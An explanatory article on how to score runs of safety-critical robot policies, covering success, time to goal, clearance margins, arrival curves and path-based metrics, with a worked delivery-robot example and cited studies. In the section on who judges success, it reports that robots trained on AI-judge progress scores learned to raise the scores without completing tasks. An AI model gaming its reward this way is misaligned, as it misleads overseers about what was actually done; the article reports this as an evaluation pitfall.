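# Scoring single rollouts of safety-critical policies by success, time to goal, constraint violation and distance to failure

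## Policies, rollouts and scores

A policy is the rule by which an automated system, such as a robot or vehicle, chooses its next action from what it observes. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others with reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A policy is safety-critical when its mistakes can injure people or destroy equipment, as with a self-driving car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system or a robot that shares a corridor with pedestrians. Developers need evidence about how such a policy behaves before they deploy it. A mathematical proof would be the best evidence, but proof methods must cover every possible execution, which often makes them impractical for large systems. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, conclude that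 testing is often the only option for complex systems. Testing means running the policy many times, usually in simulation, and studying what happens.

One such run is called a rollout, and a score is a number that an evaluator computes from it. Most scores measure whether the run reached its goal, how long it took, whether and how badly it broke a rule it had to follow, or how close it came to actual harm. The same run can do well on one of these and badly on another, so reporting only one can give a false picture of the policy.

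### One run, step by step

In one example, a delivery robot must reach a dock 10 m away within 30 s while staying at least 0.5 m from a person who crosses its path. Contact ends the run. A logger records the state of the scene (the positions and velocities of the robot and the person) ten times a second.

The example is invented, but its numbers are ordinary for robots that move among people. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) also sets a time limit of 30 s, and it counts a case of discomfort when the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person without colliding. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) uses the same time limit.

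Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give a notation for a run like this. The run begins in a starting condition X₀, which varies at random from run to run. For example, the robot may face a few degrees to the left, or the person may set off a little earlier. At each step t, the policy picks an action Uₜ, and the world moves to a new state Xₜ₊₁, which depends on the present state, the action and usually chance. The horizon T is the maximum number of steps recorded. At ten steps a second for 30 s, T = 300, so a rollout that runs to the end contains 301 states and 300 actions.

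In this notation, a policy can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop policy is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, so a delivery robot following one would drive the same way whether or not someone stood between it and the dock. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the current state. Either kind may involve chance. For instance, the policy of Zhou and colleagues maps the robot's observations to a probability distribution over velocities, from which the robot samples its next velocity.

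A deterministic policy can still give different results on different runs. Vincent and colleagues name three sources of variation that a simulator can represent: the starting condition, the transition from one state to the next, and uncertain physical parameters such as friction. In their tests with simulated walking and swimming robots, the physics was deterministic and only the starting state varied, but the total cost still differed between runs.

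### Five rollouts of the delivery robot

Suppose five rollouts of one policy turn out as follows. Clearance is the gap between the robot's body and the person's, so a clearance of zero means contact.

| Rollout | What happens | Arrival | Smallest clearance | Time below 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches the dock | 14 s | 1.10 m | none |
| B | Reaches the dock | 11 s | 0.52 m | none |
| C | Reaches the dock | 10 s | 0.35 m | 0.8 s |
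| D | Never moves | none by 30 s | 3.00 m | none |
| E | Hits the person at 6 s | none | 0 m | 0.4 s |

We treat these clearances as exact from here on, but clearances from a real log would be less certain because the closest moment can fall between two samples. If the gap changes by up to 1 m/s, samples 0.1 s apart can miss the true minimum by as much as 0.05 m, enough to put B on the wrong side of the 0.5 m rule. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by taking the smallest separation over the whole interval between two time steps.

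All the scores come from the same five recordings, but the order changes with the kind of score:

| Kind of score | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Success (at the dock within 30 s) | A, B and C level; then D and E |
| Time to goal | C, B, A; no arrival time for D or E |
| Constraint violation (time below 0.5 m) | A, B and D level; then E; then C |
| Distance to failure (smallest clearance) | D, A, B, C, E |

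C reaches the goal fastest but breaks the clearance rule on the way, so it is an unsafe success. D stays farthest from the person but never reaches the goal. A and B both reach the goal and respect the rule, so choosing between them depends on whether saving 3 s is worth giving up 0.58 m of clearance, which can't be determined by measurement.

In the third row, E scores better than C on time below 0.5 m, even though the robot hit someone in E. This is because the collision ended the run, which stopped the count. Measuring how far the robot intruded would reverse the order, since it came 0.15 m inside the limit in C and the full 0.5 m in E.

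Real robots also behave as in D. Researchers call this the freezing-robot problem, and Zhou and colleagues name it as the typical cause of timeouts in crowd navigation. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happened with DRA-MPPI, a planner that samples many candidate paths and penalises each for its risk of collision. When the planner's uncertainty about where people would be grew too large, every path it sampled had a high probability of collision, and the robot failed to reach its goal. DRA-MPPI timed out in 18.5% of runs in the paper's first set of scenarios.

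Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that some bad event never occurs, from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually does. D has no safety violations but fails on liveness. Without a time limit, no recording could prove that failure, because a robot that has stood still for an hour might still set off. The 30 s limit lets an evaluator check liveness at the end of the run.

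### A constraint and a failure are two boundaries

In the delivery example, the constraint is the 0.5 m rule and the failure is contact. A robot that breaks the rule commits a violation but does no harm unless it makes contact. Designers set a constraint some way short of the failure because distance measurements have errors, a moving robot needs room to stop, and people dislike a machine that brushes past them.

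Each boundary has its own margin, which is the signed distance to it, positive on the safe side:

| Rollout | Margin to the 0.5 m constraint | Margin to contact |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 m | +1.10 m |
| B | +0.02 m | +0.52 m |
| C | −0.15 m | +0.35 m |
| D | +2.50 m | +3.00 m |
| E | −0.50 m | 0 m |

A margin means little unless the reader knows which boundary it refers to. In B, the robot was 2 cm from breaking its rule but 52 cm from touching anyone, so saying that "B nearly went wrong" is accurate about the rule but greatly overstates the danger to the person. In C, the two columns differ even in sign, because the robot broke the constraint while still 0.35 m from causing any harm.

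The constraint and failure boundaries also differ in whether a value exactly on the boundary is acceptable. A gap of exactly 0.5 m satisfies a rule that requires at least 0.5 m, but a gap of exactly 0 m is already contact.

Real studies often use more than two distances. Van Der Meer and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the robot's training reward when it collides with a person. Below a gap of 0.2 m, which they call the social discomfort distance, they apply a smaller penalty that grows as the gap closes. At 0.1 m, it is 0.0125 per quarter-second time step, one fortieth of the collision penalty. When they evaluate the trained robot, however, they measure the share of its path on which it keeps more than 0.5 m from everyone. A pass at 0.35 m, like the one in C, therefore brings no proximity penalty in training but counts against the robot in the evaluation.

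A failure can also occur without physical contact. In an aircraft example in *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter on testing decision-making systems, a collision is any encounter in which the other aircraft comes within 50 m at the moment of crossing, so two aircraft 40 m apart count as having collided. The chapter uses this threshold because an encounter that close is already bad enough to count as a failure for its purpose. Another analyst could treat the same 50 m as a constraint and reserve "failure" for impact. Either choice works as long as the evaluator states it.

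### The cost J and the constraint function g

Vincent and colleagues attach two numbers to every rollout. The cost J measures how well the run performed, with lower values better. It is a sum of stage costs, one for each step and one for the final state:

J = c₀(X₀, U₀) + c₁(X₁, U₁) + … + c₂₉₉(X₂₉₉, U₂₉₉) + c₃₀₀(X₃₀₀)

Time to goal fits this form if each step before arrival adds 0.1 s to J and later steps add nothing. A takes 140 steps to arrive, so J = 14 s. D does not arrive within its 300 recorded steps, so J = 30 s, which is the length of the recording and doesn't show when the robot would have arrived.

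Run E is harder to score because it hit the person and its recording stops at 6 s. The same sum therefore gives it J = 6 s, the best value of the five. Vincent and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that J is still meaningful after a violation and by not cutting such runs short. Many navigation tests do cut them short. In the simulator of Zhou and colleagues, for example, an episode ends at the goal, at the time limit or on collision. An evaluator who stops runs at contact has to decide separately what value of J to assign to a run like E.

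The constraint function g looks at the whole trajectory at once, so it can hold quantities that do not add up step by step, such as a smallest clearance. The rollout satisfies the constraint when g ≤ 0. For the delivery robot,

g = 0.5 m − smallest clearance

which gives −0.60 m for A, −0.02 m for B and +0.15 m for C. A margin to the same constraint is simply −g. Margins here are positive on the safe side, then, while in the notation of Vincent and colleagues the safe side is zero and below. Corso and colleagues' usual measures, such as the miss distance between two aircraft, grow with safety in the same way as margins do.

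Such differences in direction are easy to overlook, even when two works use the same term. Van Der Meer and colleagues compute *space compliance* as the share of the path on which the robot stays more than 0.5 m from people, so a high value is good. The metrics table of *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) defines it as the share of the path on which the distance to a person is under the threshold, so on that wording a high value is bad.

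Papers also define "success" and "failure" differently. Vincent and colleagues call a rollout a success when it satisfies its constraint function, so if that function includes only the clearance rule, the motionless robot in D succeeds. Corso and colleagues count any violation of the specification as a failure, which would include C. In the delivery example, "success" always means reaching the dock in time, and "failure" always means contact.

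### From one rollout to many

J and g describe a single run. Both are random even when the policy is fixed, because the world varies. To describe the policy, an evaluator therefore needs a summary statistic over many rollouts, such as a mean, rate or quantile. *Policy Validation* defines one metric on a trajectory and another on the policy, usually the average of the first. In the aircraft example, the trajectory metric is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The better of two policies produced three collisions in 10,000 simulated encounters, so its estimated collision probability is 0.0003.

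An average is sometimes a poor summary. The mean of the smallest clearances in the five delivery rollouts is 0.99 m, almost twice the required minimum, even though the policy broke the clearance rule in two of the five and hit the person in one. Rollout D, in which the robot stayed still, contributes 3.00 m of the 4.97 m total. Without D, the mean is 0.49 m, just below the required minimum.

A quantile can be closer to what the evaluator wants to know. Vincent and colleagues point out that the 95% quantile of g is at most zero exactly when at least 95% of rollouts satisfy the constraint. They also derive bounds on such statistics from a limited number of runs.

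Different scores still rank policies differently when averaged over many rollouts. Van Der Meer and colleagues compared ten navigation policies in a first set of simulated scenarios, and a different policy led on each of three measures. A version of their own policy had the highest success rate, at 95.1% of runs. A plain neural network that maps laser scans directly to actions had the shortest mean time to the goal, at 16.93 s. DRA-MPPI had the highest space compliance, the share of the path spent more than half a metre from people, at 93.5%. The Dynamic Window Approach, a classic planner that picks velocities by clearance and heading, was the only policy that never hit a person or an obstacle, but it timed out in 32.1% of runs and had the lowest space compliance, at 79.7%.

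## When a rollout counts as a success

Success rate, the share of rollouts that reach their goal, is the most common measure in robot learning. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a guide to testing policies on physical robots, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that many papers report it without defining success. The same rollout can succeed under one reasonable definition and fail under another.

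A success predicate is the yes/no test that turns a recorded rollout into a 1 or a 0. For the delivery robot, let eₜ be its distance from the dock at step t. The simplest predicate is

S = 1 if eₜ ≤ ε at some step t ≤ T, and S = 0 otherwise

where ε is the tolerance and T is the time limit in steps. The success rate is the mean of S, which is 3/5 for runs A to E. The evaluator has to choose ε, T and the words "at some step".

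### Tolerance and time limit

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms that learn from recorded data on two tasks for a three-armed robot. In the first, the robot had to push a cube to within 2 cm of a target. The second, lifting the cube to a set pose in the air, was harder and also required its orientation to be within 22 degrees. The reward grew as the cube neared its target. On one set of real lifting data, an algorithm called IQL earned a higher average reward than another called CRR (827 against 633), but CRR succeeded more often. IQL often brought the cube close to the pose but not within the tolerance, while CRR was further off on average. With a looser tolerance, IQL might have had the higher success rate too.

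The time limit can matter just as much. Cutting the delivery robot's limit from 30 s to 12 s would make A a failure and lower the success rate from 60% to 40%, even though A kept the widest clearance of the three runs that reached the dock. C, which broke the clearance rule, would still count as a success.

Some limits are unrelated to the robot's speed. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a test of general AI models as controllers of a simulated robot arm, an episode fails after 900 control steps, but also after 80 calls to the model or when the next call would exceed a spending cap. An episode can therefore fail because of the spending cap while the arm is still on course. *RobotWorld* (2026), another test of AI models that operate robots, judges the outcome at the limit even though some recordings continue past it, so a robot that finishes late fails.

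### Any moment, the end or a dwell time

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot arms, give the example of a robot that must put an orange on a plate. If it lets go from too high, the orange can land on the plate, turn the predicate true, and then bounce or roll away. Whether that run succeeded depends on when the goal has to hold:

| Rule | Condition for success | The bouncing orange |
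|---|---|---|
| Any moment | Goal holds at one step or more | Success |
| End of run | Goal holds at the last step | Failure, if the recording continues long enough |
| Dwell time | Goal holds for k steps in a row | Failure, if the orange leaves within k steps |

All three rules are defensible, and benchmarks differ in which they use. Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks, uses the first, which *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) describes as less restrictive than requiring success at the end. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, also checks at every simulation step and still counts a success if the scene later changes. Gürtler and colleagues check only the final step.

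The any-moment rule is sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a robot stops just outside the tolerance, and each position reading has a 0.1% chance of placing it inside. Over 301 independent readings, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999³⁰¹, or about 26%. Requiring ten readings in a row inside the tolerance would make a false success practically impossible.

An end-of-run rule only works if the recording continues after the robot reaches the goal. In *From Reasoning to Action* the episode stops as soon as the check returns true, so the orange would count as placed. Even with a fixed recording length, the rule is stricter for robots that arrive early. B reached the dock at 11 s and would have to stay there for 19 s, while a robot that arrived at 29.9 s would have to stay for only 0.1 s.

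A dwell time applies the same test to every run. Luo and colleagues use a similar check outside the success predicate. After the goal first holds, they freeze the robot's pose and run the simulation for five more seconds. They then check, among other things, whether the object is properly supported, how close it is to an edge and whether it is still moving. If the orange has rolled off, the run still counts as a success but also receives a safety violation. Many of the benchmark's successes turned out to be unsafe in this or another way. Five seconds is long enough for an orange to settle, but detecting a slow leak would take longer.

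### Written criteria and starting conditions

Tolerance and timing don't help if evaluators disagree about what the task was. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a run in which a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated with the cup above the table for a few seconds, set it down and tipped it over. Of three co-authors who watched, two called the run a failure and one called it a success. They recommend writing the full criterion in advance: the robot must pick up the cup, pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it. The person who designs the behaviour should write the criterion and somebody else should apply it, because a second reader is more likely to notice gaps.

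A written criterion can still omit something that matters. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that was told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It put in the bottles and an orange, and technically succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues deliberately excluded collisions with other items from their failure criteria when they tested robots on placing an energy bar on a tray. They stated this exclusion, so readers can at least tell that a successful run may include a collision.

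A success rate depends on the test conditions as well as the policy, even when the predicate stays the same. In another of their tests, a policy for folding shirts succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the lab, the team ran it twice more from each arrangement and it failed all eight times. If the reorganisation had made no difference and the 13 successes had fallen at random among the 28 runs, the chance of the last eight all failing would be about 0.2%. The team suspected that the surroundings had shifted away from what the policy could handle, and could detect the drop only because it had kept the starting arrangements the same.

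### Partial credit

A failed run may have completed most of the task. To capture this, Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a rubric, a list of yes/no questions that the evaluator answers during each run. They applied one to three policies that controlled a pair of robot arms, which had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate:

| Runs in which the robot... | Policy A (18 runs) | Policy B (17 runs) | Policy C (23 runs) |
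|---|---|---|---|
| picked up both spatulas | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| flipped the pancake | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| picked up the pancake | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| succeeded overall | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| collided with anything | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Policy C succeeded in only 17% of its runs, but it flipped the pancake every time. Its failures began when it had to lift the pancake afterwards, so a developer knows to examine that step. The rubric also recorded two collisions for policy B, which would not have shown up in its 65% success rate.

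Evaluators often combine the results of a rollout's subtasks into one score. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, propose reporting the share of subtasks completed alongside the share of tasks completed in full. NVIDIA's benchmark gives partial credit, so a robot that grasps the right object but misses the target scores higher than one that does nothing. Graded scores can also distinguish two policies in fewer runs than pass/fail scores.

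The main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Yang and colleagues weight all subtasks equally, but the score still depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Policy C scores 68% with five subtasks (one for each of the two spatulas, the flip, the lift and the serving), but the same 23 runs score 60% if the two spatulas count as one subtask. The ranking of the policies is less sensitive to the weights here. On a weighted average of flipping and overall success, C would overtake B only if flipping carried almost 90% of the weight.

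Continuous measures of progress have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) computes progress in simulated videos from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal, and tunes the weight between the two for each task. Reporting each subtask separately, as the pancake rubric does, avoids weights.

Partial credit can also reward dangerous behavior. If the robot in E had covered 6 m of its 10 m when it hit the person, a score for distance covered would give it 0.6 and the motionless robot in D zero. *RoboAware* (2026), a study of how robots combine skills, never counts partial progress as success.

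### Who judges

In simulation, a program can compute the predicate from exact positions and contacts. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic safety checks, which work this way, with the judgments of people who watched videos of 240 rollouts without seeing the program's results. People agreed with 95.8% of the violations the program flagged, and the program caught 98.8% of those that people saw. Some of the disagreements may be human errors, since a brief contact is hard to see on video. However, a program applies its criterion exactly as written, which is why it passes a bin with an orange in it.

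A policy's own report of success is a poor substitute for an external check. *OpenRUA* ignores an agent's report that it has finished, and *From Reasoning to Action* counts an episode as a failure unless the simulator's check has returned true, even if the model marks the episode as done.

On physical robots, exact positions are usually unavailable and people do much of the judging. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. That takes time, and Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, too few to distinguish them with confidence.

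Many teams now use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text together, to judge success. The model takes the instruction and frames from the recording and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. On assembly tasks with small parts, no judge scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised the best judge's score by only 2.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

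Good results on one source don't carry over reliably to others. Navasardyan and colleagues cite WorldGym (2025), which measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on a single dataset. In their own test, the same model scored 0.69. Training a judge on robot videos has not solved this. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a score of 95.2% for such a judge on new episodes from a familiar robot model. On episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots, the trained judge rated a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it was built from, which lacked that training.

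Judging errors also distort comparisons between policies. *OSCAR* (2026), a system that generates videos of robot runs and scores them with a vision-language model, includes a check of that judge on 100 real clips with human labels. The judge recognised 66% of the successes and wrongly passed 10% of the failures. If a policy's true success rate is p, such a judge will report on average

0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

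A policy that succeeds in 99% of runs would score about 65%, and one that succeeds in 95% would score about 63%, despite failing five times as often. When the true rate is below about 23%, the judge's score is instead higher than the true rate. An evaluator who knows both of the judge's error rates can solve for the true rate p, if those error rates hold for the policy under test.

A judge's success scores may not hold if the policy learned from the same judge. Schroeder and colleagues trained robots using progress scores from general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as the only reward. The robots learned to raise the predicted progress without completing the task. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when an object merely looked close to its goal. A policy trained this way needs a different judge for evaluation, preferably a person or a direct measurement.

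### When success alone is enough

A success rate can stand alone when failures are frequent, harmless and alike.

When failures are rare, counting them gives little information about a policy's safety. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure, and a policy ten times safer will usually do the same. Even when failures are common, comparing policies takes a reasonable number of runs. Pancake policies A and B succeeded in 83% and 65% of their runs, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues still estimated an 11% probability that B was better. With ten times as many runs at about the same success rates, that probability fell to almost zero.

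The energy-bar test meets the other two conditions, at least for someone who only wants the bar on the tray. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14. When the first policy failed, it had usually missed the grasp or dropped the bar early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Either mistake wastes only a few seconds with an energy bar, but dropping a pan of hot oil would be far worse than misplacing it, and the nearly equal success rates would not show that difference.

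The delivery robot's unsuccessful runs, D and E, are neither harmless nor alike, so its success rate can't stand alone.

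## Time to goal and the rollouts that never arrive

Two policies can have the same success rate and still differ greatly in speed. Time to goal measures that difference. It is the first time in a rollout at which the success predicate holds. For the delivery robot, which records its distance eₜ from the dock ten times a second, it is

τ = 0.1 s × (the smallest t for which eₜ ≤ ε)

This gives 14 s for A, 11 s for B and 10 s for C. In D and E the robot never reaches the dock, so τ is undefined. An evaluator who wants one number for the policy has to decide how to handle these two runs, and that decision can change the result more than any difference between A, B and C.

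Time to goal also depends on how the predicate is worded. Many navigation tests require the robot to stop at the goal. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) counts a run as successful only if the robot is within 0.2 m of the goal and gives a command to end the run. A robot that drives past the goal at 8 s, turns round and stops there at 20 s has a time to goal of 20 s under that rule, but 8 s under a rule that only requires it to reach the goal at some point. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls the success rate under the looser rule the oracle success rate. If it is much higher than the ordinary rate, the robot often reaches the goal but fails to stop there.

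### Averages when some runs fail

The simplest average uses only the successes, which gives (14 + 11 + 10) / 3 = 11.7 s. However, a policy can improve this figure by failing on its slow cases. If the robot in A had broken down at 13 s, the mean would have fallen to 10.5 s, despite one fewer delivery.

Another option is to record the full time limit for every failure. The mean is then (14 + 11 + 10 + 30 + 30) / 5 = 19.0 s. Ending early no longer lowers E's recorded time, so a policy can't improve its mean by abandoning hard cases.

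Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SLIM*, used this rule to test a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot had 90 s to find a cube, pick it up and drop it in a basket. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and shows what the mean over successes would have been:

| Controller (60 runs each) | Success rate | Mean time, failures charged 90 s | Mean over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
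| SLIM | 78.3% | 43.8 s | about 31 s |
| Expert human operator | 75.0% | 65.5 s | about 57 s |
| SLIM trained without a reward for raising the arm | 5.0% | 87.3 s | about 36 s |

The controller in the last row succeeded in only three of its 60 runs. If time to goal were averaged over successes alone, the controller would look much faster than the human operator, who succeeded in 45.

Counting failed rollouts as taking the full time limit also has a weakness, because the result depends on the limit. If the delivery robot had 60 s and D still never moved, the mean would rise from 19.0 s to 31.0 s with no change in the robot's behavior. With a limit of 12 s, A would also fail, but the mean would drop to 11.4 s. The limit also affects comparisons between policies. Zhang and colleagues report that SLIM works at about 1.5 times the speed of the human operator. Over successes alone, the ratio is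 about 1.85, and with a limit of 180 s it would be about 1.4, assuming that none of the failed runs succeeded in the extra time.

Another solution is to stop timing at an event that happens in every run. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, tested a small boat that steers towards floating waste. They drew a line through the target at right angles to the direct route and stopped timing when the boat first crossed it, whether it hit the target or missed. They then divided the time by the starting distance so that they could average runs with targets 3 m and 9 m away. In one field run, with one thruster at half power, the boat missed, turned back and reached the target on a later approach. That run counts as a miss, but the time of its first pass is still included in the average.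 The average therefore measures time to first pass and should be reported with the success rate.

### The arrival curve

An evaluator can avoid assigning a time to failed runs by plotting the arrival curve F(t), the share of all rollouts that have arrived by time t. For the delivery robot, F is zero until 10 s, when rollout C arrives and F rises to 0.2. It reaches 0.4 at 11 s and 0.6 at 14 s, then stays flat until the recordings end at 30 s.

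Several familiar measures can be read off this curve. Its height at any time limit is the success rate for that limit. The median time to goal is the time at which the curve first reaches one half, here 14 s, and it needs no invented value for D or E. The area above the curve, up to the limit, is the mean with failures charged the limit:

10 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.4 = 19.0 s

Statisticians call this area the restricted mean survival time. The name comes from medicine, where the event of interest is usually a death.

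### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Simple counting works for these five rollouts because each one ended in an arrival, a collision or the common 30 s limit. If a recording stops early for an unrelated reason, such as a full disk, the run is censored, meaning its arrival time is unknown. Suppose B's recording had ended at 10.5 s. Counting B as a failure would give a final share of 2/5 = 0.40. Dropping it would give 2/4 = 0.50, but would ignore that B had not arrived by 10.5 s, when C already had.

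The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as its recording lasts. It works as follows:

1. List the times t₁, t₂, … at which at least one run arrives.
2. For each time tᵢ, count the nᵢ runs that have neither arrived nor been lost from observation just before it, and the dᵢ runs that arrive at it.
3. The estimated chance that a run still waiting just before tᵢ fails to arrive at tᵢ is 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ.
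4. A run that has not arrived by time t must have failed to arrive at every earlier tᵢ, so multiply these chances together and subtract the product from one:

F(t) = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) …, over all tᵢ ≤ t

Five runs, including C, had not yet reached the goal just before C arrived at 10 s. B was lost at 10.5 s, which left three (A, D and E) just before A arrived at 14 s. The final share of runs that arrive is 1 − (4/5)(2/3) = 0.47, between the two cruder answers.

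E needs more care. Its recording also stops early, at 6 s, so software that marks every run without an arrival as censored will remove it from the count at that point. But the robot in E had hit someone, and contact ends the run, so it was never going to arrive. The evaluator should set its arrival time to infinity and leave it among the waiting runs. With B's recording complete again, the two treatments give:

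| Time | Waiting, E censored at 6 s | F(t) | Waiting, E never arrives | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 4 | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 | 5 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 |
| 11 s | 3 | 1 − (3/4)(2/3) = 0.50 | 4 | 1 − (4/5)(3/4) = 0.40 |
| 14 s | 2 | 1 − (3/4)(2/3)(1/2) = 0.75 | 3 | 1 − (4/5)(3/4)(2/3) = 0.60 |

Only 0.60 matches the three arrivals in five runs. Censoring E spreads its share of the total equally over the other four runs. Three of those four arrive, so a run that ended in a collision counts as three quarters of an arrival. This mistake overstates a policy's arrival rate more when the policy crashes more often.

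Censoring a run that could still have arrived can also bias the estimate if the reason it stopped is related to how it was going. Suppose an operator saw that the robot in D was stuck and ended the recording at 12 s. Treating D as censored would raise the final share from 0.60 to 0.70, because the estimate would give the stuck robot the same prospects as the runs still in progress at 12 s. The method is valid only when censored runs have the same prospects as those that remain.

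### Arrival curves for a real robot arm

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies this method to a robot arm that moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy works at Positronic Robotics, the company behind the benchmark. Four learned policies, all fine-tuned on the same 449 demonstrations, controlled the same arm in random order, and the operator did not know which one was running. People also operated the arm remotely in 396 runs, which set a reference speed.

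One run contains many placements, so the clock restarts after each success. If the arm loses an item outside the workspace, leaves a dropped item uncollected or triggers a safety stop, Arkhangelskiy sets the arrival time for that placement to infinity. If time runs out, he treats the unfinished placement as censored, reasoning that the policy was still working. Depending on the policy, 64% to 89% of episodes ended this way, so the assumption matters. A frozen arm, like the robot in D, would also count as still working and could push the curve too high.

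The best policies took about seven times as long per placement as the human operators, whose mean was 10.5 s with a cap of 240 s. SmolVLA was clearly the slowest of the four, at 165.8 s. The order of the other three depended on the measure:

| Measure | OpenPI π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of placements done within 30 s | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Mean time, capped at 240 s | 77.7 s | 77.2 s | 100.9 s |
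| Speed relative to human operators, averaged over objects | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Chance of being faster than a human placement | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.134 |

OpenPI and GR00T swap places between rows, but no test in the paper could distinguish them. The change in ACT's position is more informative. Its arrival curve rises faster at first and later falls below the other two, so it completes more placements very quickly but takes longer on average. When curves cross like this, a single number hides the difference, and which policy ranks first depends on the number chosen.

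The curves can also reveal differences between policies with fewer runs. Arkhangelskiy used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest vertical gap between two curves, and averaged the gaps over the four objects. When he drew repeated samples from the data, the test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 runs per policy and object, and needed 30 for OpenPI and ACT. Comparing success rates at 30 s or 60 s did not reach 80% for either pair with up to 30 runs. He also estimates that the test needs roughly thirty times fewer runs than a standard test of success rates, but that figure is less convincing because it compares curves whose largest gaps average 12 to 18 percentage points with a difference in success rate of only 5 points, and larger differences are easier to detect.

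An arrival curve doesn't show why the missing runs failed. ACT lost items outside the workspace most often, in 5.7% of placements, and SmolVLA had the most safety stops, but both kinds of failure lower a curve in the same way.

### Path length, completion time and throughput

Times from different routes are hard to compare, because a robot takes longer to cross a warehouse than a bedroom. Success weighted by path length (SPL) addresses this by comparing the robot's path with the shortest possible one. For each run,

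SPL = S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is the success predicate, ℓ is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path that the robot took. The policy's score is the mean over all runs. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended SPL as the primary measure for navigation, and the 2026 survey still calls it a key metric.

The score combines reliability and efficiency, so different policies can receive the same value. In an example that *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats from the original proposal, a robot that succeeds in half its runs, taking the shortest path each time it succeeds, scores 0.5, as does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. For a safety-critical robot, the first policy's failures might be collisions, while the second policy might only use extra battery charge.

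Suppose the delivery robot drove 12 m in A to give the person room, 10.5 m in B and a straight 10 m in C. The SPL scores are 0.83, 0.95 and 1.00, so C scores highest despite breaking the clearance rule, and A scores lowest despite having the widest clearance. SPL counts distance, not time, so a robot that stood still for 15 s and then drove straight to the dock would also score 1.00. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that turning on the spot doesn't lower SPL for the same reason. It also warns against comparing SPL across routes of very different lengths. A detour of 1 m lowers the score to 0.67 on a 2 m route but only to 0.95 on a 20 m route.

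Yokoyama and colleagues proposed success weighted by completion time (SCT) because the shortest path is not always the fastest. A robot that can steer while moving may save time by taking a wide curve, while one that follows the shortest path has to slow down or stop at each corner. Their score has the same form:

SCT = S × t* / max(τ, t*)

where t* is the shortest time in which this particular robot could reach the goal. They estimate t* with a planner that knows the map and the robot's maximum speeds. On a real robot, a policy that could drive in curves was 35% faster than one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

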